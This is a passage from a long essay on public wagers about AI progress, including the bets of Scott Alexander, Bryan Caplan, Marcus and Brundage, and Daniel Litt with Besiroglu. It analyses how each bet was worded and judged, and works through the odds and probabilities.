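Later results suggest the concession was right. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had solved about 95% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems, and the contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers. A strict judge might have refused to accept a sample of MATH or asked whether some of its problems had leaked into the training data. But if both results count, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the bet about five months before its deadline.

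Two other events are harder to judge. No known training run had come near 10³⁰ operations by the end of 2025, but whether the billion-dollar alternative was met depends on how one prices the hardware. Barnett and a reader had already disagreed over whether a lab would meet it by training several models on one very expensive machine. Developers had also largely stopped reporting scores on APPS. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, Barnett had said he expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on his benchmarks. The pair's chance of winning on the market was 8%.

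The two physical events almost certainly did not happen in time. Tesla never published the error rate the bet called for, and no public report showed a robot putting away dishes that quickly and reliably. Barnett was apparently right to keep his view about the dishes. He may have given up too easily on Tesla, since his definition of a major mistake included any error that would have kept the car from reaching its destination, and such errors are much more common than crashes.

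Both men have since bet that AI will progress quickly. Barnett bet against Caplan, and Besiroglu has a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt about AI writing research papers, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

### Five pictures and a three-year deadline

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It could produce all the objects he asked for but kept combining them wrongly. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was a creature that was half woman and half raven. DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to put parts together in the right relations. Alexander guessed that a few months of research and a slightly better language model would fix most of these problems.

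A commenter named Vitor thought this naive. In his view the errors showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and truly solving them would be as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. He offered to bet, and Alexander proposed the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best image generator of the day, which Alexander would choose, five prompts:

1. In stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
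2. In oils: a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

The system would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one image was right in every detail for at least three of the five prompts. The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

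The prompts test whether a system attaches each detail to the right thing. Lipstick normally goes on people, so a program that only reproduces common combinations will put it on the astronaut instead of the fox. The pass rule, however, was generous. Suppose each image has a probability q of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one image in ten is right is then

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰,

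which is about 65% when q is 10%. A system that got only one image in ten right would pass at least three prompts, and win the bet for Alexander, about 77% of the time. At one image in fifteen his chances would be even. The prompts weren't equally hard, so these figures are rough, but they show how little Vitor could afford to let the systems improve.

### The premature victory

Three months later Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google had let him try his prompts on its unreleased generator Imagen, and by his count it got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Parti, another Google system, got two right and a third only in its eleventh image, one past the limit. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none right. Since Google had announced Imagen in May, he thought AI had probably reached this level before he made the bet.

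Readers objected, with good reason. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, which the original terms did not mention. He then accepted a robot in a small hat as the farmer, reasoning that he could not expect a closer match. The terms also required every detail to be right, and they set the test for June 2025 without providing for an early win.

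Edwin Chen, the founder of the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his professional labelers examine the pictures. They accepted only the cat. They thought the llama had something more like a globe than a bell on its tail, the robot did not look much like a farmer and was not really in a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. Surge AI described the stake as $3,000, but Alexander put it at $100.

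| Date | System | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Forecasters expected an earlier win. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance that a system would pass to Chen's satisfaction that year at 90%, but none did. Chen's team reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that both systems had fallen short. DALL-E 3 did better, but its llama had no bell on its tail and its raven had no key. Some commenters on the prediction markets were furious with Chen, but he seems to have been right, because the rule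 demanded every detail.

The claims from late 2024 are stronger. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, credited Google's newer generator, Imagen 3, with four of the five prompts, using only four images for each. Alexander counted three in a set of Imagen 3 pictures from December. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue.

On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all five prompts, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander accepted that the judges had been right to reject the earlier systems, which had got some pictures right more or less by coincidence. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded too but complained that Alexander had shifted the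 terms slightly to suit the systems' limitations and had claimed victory too early. In his later account, Alexander says that the two of them had agreed on the robots.

### Did the pictures show understanding?

Alexander concluded from the win that understanding differs from pattern matching only in degree. He thinks a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call the result understanding when the patterns are as deep as the ones people use. Critics had said for years that AI only matches patterns and will never understand anything, but in his view it has so far managed every task that people said required real understanding.

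In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. He objected to the opening sentence of Alexander's post, which said the bet had been about whether AI would "master" compositionality. He argued that getting a few prompts right does not show that a system can handle others. Within an hour he had found half a dozen failures. When he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, GPT-4o drew a man with two arms and a bear with two heads. It failed on all four attempts.

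He also suspected contamination, because the prompts had been public for three years and might have entered the training data, or a company might have hired people to make examples like them. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. One of Marcus's own tests supports Alexander, because GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt is much like the ones in the bet, and GPT-4o should have failed on it if it had only memorized pictures for the five original prompts.

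Marcus's point about mastery is stronger, and Alexander had conceded part of it in his post. He had asked GPT-4o to draw a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. It could not get the picture quite right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the system has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once AI could plan a picture, draw part of it and check the result against the prompt.

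Their remaining disagreement is about how fast the failures recede as prompts get longer, which five short prompts cannot measure. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that easy counterexamples would still exist at the end of 2027 because of limitations built into LLMs, but he set no stake and did not define "easy". He had also written that he stayed out of the original bet because he thought it was stupid, since developers can always fix specific known problems. Vitor had accepted the original terms, though, and a critic who thought the systems had no model of the world should have expected them to fail on the frisbee as well as the bear.

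### Bryan Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet on his opinions and had not lost a public bet in nearly two decades. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* Caplan compared it to a very weak student at his university.

Caplan's reasons for doubting AI were general. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. One reader pointed out that someone who always predicts failure will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious to everyone. Another reader thought exams were a poor target for a bet, since few people would pay for a system that passes them.

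Barnett, who by then worked at the research group Epoch AI, took the bet for $500. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one try at each exam. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six.

Because Caplan is both a bettor and the grader, Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, or another economist they agree on, if he thinks an exam is flawed or the grading unfair. The economist can throw out the exam and substitute the next most recent one. If Tabarrok removes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, much as Caplan had paid Yudkowsky.

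GPT-4 came out in March. A reader gave it the same midterm, and Caplan graded the answers. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported a score of 73, which was above the A cutoff of 60 and would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Barnett had graded the exam independently, trying to match Caplan's strictness, and also gave it an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He was not yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

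GPT-4 got full marks on questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in the assigned readings. It scored only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply and demand question about whether mechanics' wages rise when the government requires a license that does nothing for quality. It answered "not necessarily," but wages do rise, because there are fewer mechanics and demand is unchanged. A system could fail this question and still get an A on the exam.

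Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included the model answers. Knowledgeable friends told him it had not. To check, he gave GPT-4 his newest exam, from a different course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) scored it 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A. This is better evidence than the first A, since GPT-4 could not have seen the answers.

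GPT-4 did much worse on another economist's exams. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, also from 2023, a professor at the University of Rochester reported that it scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his recent finals for second-year students. The older ChatGPT scored zero. But the bet is about Caplan's exams, and GPT-4 got A's on both of the ones it had taken.

Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five A's in six would be

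(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%,

so his forecast gave him roughly an 89% chance of winning. After GPT-4's first A he put his chances at 10% to 15%, and said that he would need luck. That corresponds to an AI that gets an A on about nine exams out of ten.

Caplan wrote that his base rates had failed and that AI was the exception to his rule, but he refused to concede, partly because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. He does not appear to have conceded since. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have put his chances at 7%. Much stronger models have come out since 2023, and he seems very unlikely to win unless his exams change a great deal.

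### How long the tasks took

Vitor came closest on timing. He bet that the five pictures would take more than three years, and they took between two and a half and three, depending on whether one accepts Alexander's own count for Imagen 3. Alexander missed by more in the other direction, having first expected the problem to go away within months, but he won because he had given himself three years. Vitor's explanation was less accurate than his date, because he thought the task required complete artificial intelligence and the systems that passed did not have it.

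Barnett had expected the second of his seven events between 2026 and 2030. If the MATH and Olympiad results count, it happened in July 2025, so he was off by five months to four and a half years. Caplan's forecast was the furthest off. He gave even odds of an A by 2029, and GPT-4 earned its first A about two months after the bet began.

Barnett and Caplan both based their bets on outdated evidence of what AI could do. Barnett relied on an old, small model's score on MATH. Caplan relied on ChatGPT, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and spent the following months testing it, so the model that would earn an A on his exam already existed when he made the bet.

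## The ten-task bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, December 2024

Two and a half years after he first challenged Musk, Marcus found someone who would bet against him. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage published a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Marcus and Brundage wrote in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

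### What Brundage expected

Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, where he led the policy research and AGI readiness teams. Before that he worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and wrote that neither any leading lab nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI broke up his team, according to the LessWrong post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. He was working independently when he made the bet. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for outside audits of the most advanced AI models, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported.

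Ten days before the bet, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to be in use within a few years. His argument relied largely on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted toward the attempts that score well. Brundage thought that with enough trial and error, AI could outdo people at any well-defined task.

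He also thought companies had barely begun to scale up this kind of training. He expected that within a few years at most they would combine it with programs that operate a computer, build much bigger data centers, and use AI to do more of the work of improving AI. He thought this would take a lot of effort but no major new method. Marcus, by contrast, had written in 2022 that the field would have to invent other techniques.

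Brundage admitted that he had no airtight argument. He denied that people inside the labs had secret insight, and said that the evidence was already public. But his argument depends heavily on problems being "well-defined". A computer can repeatedly check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests, so it can easily supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Nobody has a comparable way to score a great novel or a discovery that changes a field, so his argument is much stronger for some of the ten tasks than for others. Brundage allowed that some problems might be easier than others to set up for such training, but he thought that nothing people do on a computer was safe from it.

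The two men disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but much less about whether rapid progress would be good. They wrote that the bet did not indicate what either of them wanted. Brundage was not sure that such rapid progress was ideal and thought there should be "brakes". Marcus also worried about rapid progress unless researchers made major advances in getting AI to act in line with human values.

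### Ten tasks without a body

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two lists that Marcus had published. One was the five tests in his 2022 letter to Musk. The other was in an essay from April 2024, a few days after he offered Musk a million-dollar bet. Marcus (2024) listed eleven things that ordinary people do and three that only the most skilled people do, all of which he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025.

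The bettors described the first four of their ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, the next two as needing the ability of an expert, and the last four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people.

| | Task, in short | Level | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | 2022 and 2024 |
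| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | 2024 |
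| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who need not be an expert | Expert | 2022 |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
| 9 | Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into formal proofs | Limit of human ability | 2022 |

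Seven of the fourteen items in the 2024 essay are physical tasks, including driving in an unfamiliar place, riding a mountain bike on forest trails, cleaning a stranger's house and babysitting. Marcus and Brundage dropped all seven, along with the kitchen test from 2022. They said they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and that Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The choice suited Brundage, since the physical tasks were probably the ones Marcus was most likely to win. It also fits Brundage's forecast, which was about cognitive work.

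Marcus drew up the 2024 list to answer Musk's forecast that AI would soon be smarter than any one human, which helps explain why a test of general intelligence includes the Pulitzer Prize. To refute the forecast, he needed only one intellectual task that the best people still did better than AI, so he looked to the best writers and scientists. He conceded that AI might manage a few of the items in time, but did not believe it would manage all of them.

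In the bet with Brundage, the same items became part of a test that AI passes by completing eight of the ten tasks. Readers under Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that hardly any person could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a paper worthy of a Nobel Prize. One thought these tasks went well beyond AGI and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The tasks do ask for more than AGI, since Marcus's own 2022 definition requires only a system as resourceful and reliable as a person, and almost everyone would fail the last four tasks. But this criticism has less force against the bet, because Brundage had predicted AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain, and a fair test of that has to include some things that only the best people can do.

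The bettors also made three of these tasks harder than they were in the essay by requiring AI to produce the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement". A prize-winning book that a novelist wrote with a chatbot would therefore not count as a success for AI, and neither would a discovery by a laboratory that used AI to analyze its data.

Brundage had also predicted automated employees that could quickly learn nearly any job people do on a computer, but the ten tasks don't test this. Most of them end in a finished product such as a brief or a screenplay, which a system can produce without coping with interruptions or the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. AI could therefore conceivably pass eight of the ten and still be a poor employee. A reader who worked in IT support suggested testing the prediction by having AI do everything an IT department does for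 a month without human help, including troubleshooting, installing updates and recovering when an update goes wrong.

### How the judges will decide

A panel of judges whom both men accept will settle the bet. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone they like, and may take months to decide, so the result may not come until well into 2028. As of June 2026, the published terms did not name the judges or specify how many there would be or how they would vote. In the comments, Marcus said only that he was not a judge.

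This could become a problem because the terms contain no procedure for breaking a deadlock. Both men could easily promise mutual agreement in 2024, when neither knew which tasks would be in dispute, but by the end of 2027 each will have a good idea of which candidates would favor his side. Kapor and Kurzweil avoided a deadlock by letting each side pick one committee member and having those two pick the third.

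Judges' discretion does help with tasks that have no clear right answer. One reader described a holiday argument about how far the audience of *The Sound of Music* is meant to see the Baroness as a Nazi sympathizer. People who had seen the film more than five times could not settle it. Marcus replied that nobody expected machines to be magic, and that if he were a judge, he would accept an answer that called the question hard and gave considerations on each side.

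The judges must also decide whether AI could do each task by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, even if no existing system does it. For that cost, the bettors suggested about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They did not want Brundage to lose because no company saw enough money in building, say, an obituary writer.

Testing all ten tasks at those rates would cost $10 million in computing, or 500 times Brundage's stake, and take 100 weeks of someone's time. The judges will presumably test whatever systems are available and estimate the rest. That seems workable for obituaries, because a model that writes good biographies can very likely learn to write obituaries too. It is much less workable for the hardest tasks, since only an actual discovery would be convincing evidence that AI can make a Nobel-caliber one. Even then, the judges would have a few months to recognize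 a breakthrough, while Nobel committees usually wait years.

The bettors compromised on whether one system must do everything. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, because a person would not write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. The tailoring must be cheap enough that the result is not a bespoke system for a single task. Marcus had set a stricter condition in June 2024, when he amended his 2022 offer to Musk to require that a single system pass all three required tests. The judges may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

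The rule matters most for science. One reader argued that a specialized program such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could pass the discovery task. The people behind AlphaFold had just shared a Nobel Prize. But a team of experts designed it for a single problem that people had chosen and defined, so it would probably violate both the ban on bespoke systems and the requirement of little or no human involvement.

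Another reader raised the more difficult objection that the terms do not specify how often a system must succeed, so Brundage's side could pick its best results. For example, if a program invented a case in 30% of its legal briefs, its supporters could show the judges one of the other 70%, even though its chance of writing 20 briefs in a row without an invented case would be less than one in a thousand. Only the novel and code tasks include the word "reliably". The judges can address this by choosing their own test cases and counting the failures, but they are not required to.

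The code task has another gap, because the number of lines is a poor measure of a program's difficulty. As a reader noted, an operating system's core is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and 10,000 lines in one programming language can do hundreds of times as much as 10,000 in another. The judges will have to pick the programs, and Brundage's chances on this task depend a good deal on their choice.

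Some readers worried that companies would train their systems to pass these particular tests. The terms give some protection by requiring a previously unseen film, new novels and original puzzles. A company could still train its system on thousands of other films and novels, but that would develop the ability the bet is meant to measure.

### Obituaries and proofs

Marcus and Brundage have amended two tasks since first writing them. They clarified that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. This gives the judges a standard for comparison, but it also makes the task harder, which helps Marcus. The original wording asked for something engaging without obvious hallucinations, which a careful adult might manage. The *Times* employs professional journalists to write its obituaries, so the task now arguably belongs with the expert ones.

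The amendment to the proof task helps Brundage. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the challenge's setup and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Formalizing a proof requires stating every definition it uses in symbolic language and proving every earlier theorem it relies on, down to results already in a library of formal mathematics. A short paper can depend on thousands of pages that nobody has formalized, so the original task would have made AI translate a large part of mathematics before it could start on the paper itself.

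Under the new terms, the judges will test only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in the formal libraries, or that someone could trace back to the libraries by reading at most N more pages in other papers. The system must succeed on 20 out of 20 such papers, from different areas of mathematics. The 2022 version specified neither a sample nor a pass mark.

Passing is demanding because the system must formalize all 20 papers. If it formalizes each one with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of passing is r²⁰. That is about 36% when r is 95%, 50% when r is nearly 97%, and 82% when r is 99%. The terms don't specify who will choose the papers or how many attempts the system gets at each.

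The published terms also still listed N as "TBA" in June 2026. A small N would restrict the test to papers close to what the libraries already cover, while a large N would let in papers that need a lot of extra groundwork and so bring back much of the difficulty Litt had objected to. The two men would be wise to agree on N before anyone knows which value would decide the task.

### The odds and the pledge

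Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

The bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of passing eight of the ten tasks. This fits the "almost certain" in his essay, though he wrote "a few years" there and the bet allows exactly three. Marcus and Brundage described the bet as a test of views Brundage had already stated.

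Marcus breaks even on average if he has a 9% chance of winning, so he could have accepted the bet while expecting to lose. If he had given AI an 85% chance of success, the bet would still have been worth an average of $1,300 to his chosen charity, net of his own expected payment. The odds are therefore almost no guide to his confidence, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from them. A better guide is his forecast in *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025) that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

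In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose about $16,300 on average.

These calculations treat the donations as losses, but both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. Brundage will give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the winner will choose the charities for all of it. The result will therefore not change how much either man gives away.

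Paying the winnings to charity greatly lowers the stakes but leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does a fraction v as much good as a dollar given to his own. Compared with each man giving his own stake to his own charity, winning gains Brundage $2,000 × (1 − v) and losing costs him $20,000 × (1 − v). The ratio is ten to one, so he still breaks even at a 91% chance of winning. If he thinks Marcus's charity is 90% as good as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of only $2,000.

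The pledge makes the odds weaker evidence of what Brundage believes than if he were risking his savings. Someone who planned to give $20,000 to charity anyway would lose little by accepting a bad bet. Brundage was still risking his reputation, and he had published his forecast under his own name before he made the bet. The two men wrote that they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money.

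### Why the six easier tasks are not enough

To win, Brundage needs AI to pass eight of the ten tasks. Even if it passes all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones, it must also pass two of the four hardest, plus one more for each easier task it fails. Only one of the four hardest is about formal proofs, so AI must also produce at least one of the following: Pulitzer-caliber books, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery.

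An example shows how much this costs him. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of passing each of the six easier tasks and a 50% chance of passing each of the four hardest, and that all ten results are independent. Brundage can then win in three ways:

| Easier tasks passed | Chance of this | Hardest tasks needed | Chance of passing enough | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 73.5% | At least 2 | 68.8% | 50.5% |
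| 5 of 6 | 23.2% | At least 3 | 31.3% | 7.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 3.1% | All 4 | 6.3% | 0.2% |

The total is 58%. A 50% chance of a Nobel-caliber discovery within three years is a bold forecast, and 95% is very high for tasks as strict as bug-free code, but someone who believed these estimates should still have refused Brundage's side of the bet. At 58% they would lose about $7,200 on average. To reach 91%, they would have to raise their estimate for each of the four hardest tasks from 50% to about 79%, or to about 69% if they were certain of the six easier ones.

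The threshold matters as much as the odds, because a person who needs eight tasks can be right about most of the list and still lose badly. One reader who asked to join the bet on Marcus's side said he would accept a threshold of seven tasks, or even six. With the same chances for each task, Brundage would win 86% of the time if he needed seven and 97% if he needed six.

### If the tasks succeed or fail together

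The ten results are surely not independent, because faster or slower progress in general AI models would shift the odds on every task in the same direction. The same panel will judge all ten, so judges who are strict about "Pulitzer-caliber" will probably be strict about "Oscar-caliber" too. The book and screenplay tasks are especially closely related, since both require a long, coherent story worth telling.

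In the extreme case, AI either passes all four of the hardest tasks or fails all four, while the six easier tasks each keep an independent 95% chance of success.

| Chance of passing each of the four hardest | Brundage's chance if they are independent | Brundage's chance if they go together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% |

Correlation between the four hardest tasks helps Brundage if AI is unlikely to pass them and hurts him if it is likely to. He needs two of the four. If each pass is unlikely, correlation raises the chance of getting two at once, but if each is likely, it raises the chance that a single cause makes all four fail. The true degree of correlation lies somewhere between the two columns, and it matters a lot because Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning. He can reach that with a 79% chance on each of the hardest tasks if they are independent,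 but he needs 91% if all four pass or fail together.

Brundage did not expect the field to run out of ideas, chips or energy unless there was a war over AI, or a catastrophe led governments to crack down on it. Either event could set back every task at once and lose him the bet even if he was right about the technology. At the odds he accepted, the bet favors him only if the combined chance of a war, a crackdown, an ordinary slowdown or an unusually strict panel is less than 9%.

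## Bets on mathematics, driverless cars and jobs, 2025 and 2026

Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose objections led to the change in Marcus and Brundage's proof task, bet in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write research papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field. He conceded in August 2026, more than three and a half years early.

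### Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu

Litt is a professor at the University of Toronto who works on number theory and algebraic geometry. On March 9, 2025, he started a thread on X mocking the more excited predictions about AI, writing, "When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you." In the discussion that followed, he said that AI would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within the next couple of decades, according to *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Be Giant's interview with him.

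Tamay Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet. He had taken the side of slower progress in 2022, when he and Barnett offered to bet on seven events, but by 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning. He put up $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance. Litt added that AI would quite likely play some part in such a paper by then but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

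The criteria appear on a Manifold market that Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set up for the bet:

- The best models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025.
- They must do new research autonomously, without detailed guidance on the mathematics.
- They may use $100,000 worth of computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation.
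- They must be able to do it repeatedly, although one enormous achievement, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough.
- Litt decides.

Litt described the standard slightly differently in a February 2026 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). There the papers had to be comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025". That sounds harder, since one Manifold commenter counted around 40 *Annals* papers a year. The Manifold criteria are probably the better guide, because Litt discussed them with traders when the bet was new.

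As in Caplan's bet, one of the bettors, Litt, is the judge, but Besiroglu had no third party like Tabarrok to appeal to. Instead, Litt promised to err on the side of giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear, for example if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

### How much the bet demanded

One trader asked whether "repeatable" meant that a few good papers out of several thousand attempts would be enough, or that the average cost of a good paper had to stay under $100,000. Another participant took it to mean the average cost. That average is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, so a system that spent $2,000 per attempt could fail 49 times out of 50 without exceeding $100,000 per good paper.

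But a system would hardly be working autonomously if a professional mathematician had to find the one good paper in its pile. In Epoch AI's podcast interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt described how hard this sorting had become. Over about two months he had counted 12 or 13 new papers that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in algebraic geometry. All but one were nonsense, and from the writing he was fairly sure that LLMs had produced them. Spotting nonsense used to take him ten seconds, but now it took a few minutes, because the introductions read well and the errors were in the middle.

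A skeptical trader was more worried that a company might dishonestly claim an autonomous result that had involved a lot of human help, since companies stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars by appearing to make large advances in AI. This is a reasonable worry. Outsiders can check a proof, but they cannot see how much guidance the system got, so Litt would have had to rely on the company's account or run the system himself.

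Another commenter thought that if AI met the criteria, a runaway acceleration of technology would probably be under way. At $100,000 a paper, a company could match a year of the *Annals* for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the commenter thought would be worth more than all the mathematics that people do in a year. The company could then use the same ability for AI research. The argument is weak because it assumes that a system able to write some *Annals* papers could write any number of them on any subject. Litt made the same assumption when he took the bet, and later named it as one of his mistakes.

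### Why Litt expected to win

Litt thought that the models knew far more mathematics than any person but could do surprisingly little with it. He gave his fullest explanation in an appearance on the Epoch AI podcast, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates to January 2026. He argued that doing well on hard problems is a good sign that a person can do research, because people have limited knowledge and must discover the missing steps themselves. A model that has absorbed the whole literature may only have to recall them. He said that anyone who scored as well as the models on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems, would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models were not successful researchers.

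He thought the biggest obstacle was the length of the tasks. No model could do work that takes a person six months, and he did not think this limit was specific to mathematics. He would not be surprised to see models do high-quality research once they could manage software projects on that scale. He had made a similar point the previous July, after AI systems reached gold-medal scores on the Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted him as saying that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while research takes months or years.

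The length of a task also mattered because, Litt said, mathematicians get to know a new kind of object by working out examples and special cases until they have a feel for it. A model could look up a paper on the object, but to learn it in any deeper sense it would have to be trained again, which costs vastly more than asking a person to think about it. When Litt asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were "almost always nonsense". He listed what would change his mind: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the beginnings of a theory, or a technique with no obvious precursor in the literature.

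He was mostly describing the models he had used, and he did not claim that they could never improve. He suspected that the analogies and philosophies mathematicians develop, which can seem mystical, might only be compressed versions of a great deal of reading and practice. He said his forecast was still around 25%, perhaps a little higher, and rested mainly on "vibes". The field he had bet on also suited him, since he thought models were much weaker in number theory and algebraic geometry than in areas where they could write code to look for an answer.

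By then Litt also considered the bet "a very poor proxy" for what he and Besiroglu had been arguing about, whether AI would have an absolute advantage over people in mathematical research. Some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* every year, and Litt had done it once, but he was not redundant, because they think differently and he could prove things that they probably wouldn't. An AI that wrote *Annals* papers might be like another such colleague.

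Litt had already written a stricter question on July 17, 2025. In *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (Litt, 2025), he promised to judge in three years whether publicly available AI had surpassed most professional mathematicians, such as himself.

| | Bet with Besiroglu | Litt's own question |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | March 2030 | July 17, 2028 |
| Field | Number theory | All areas of mathematical research |
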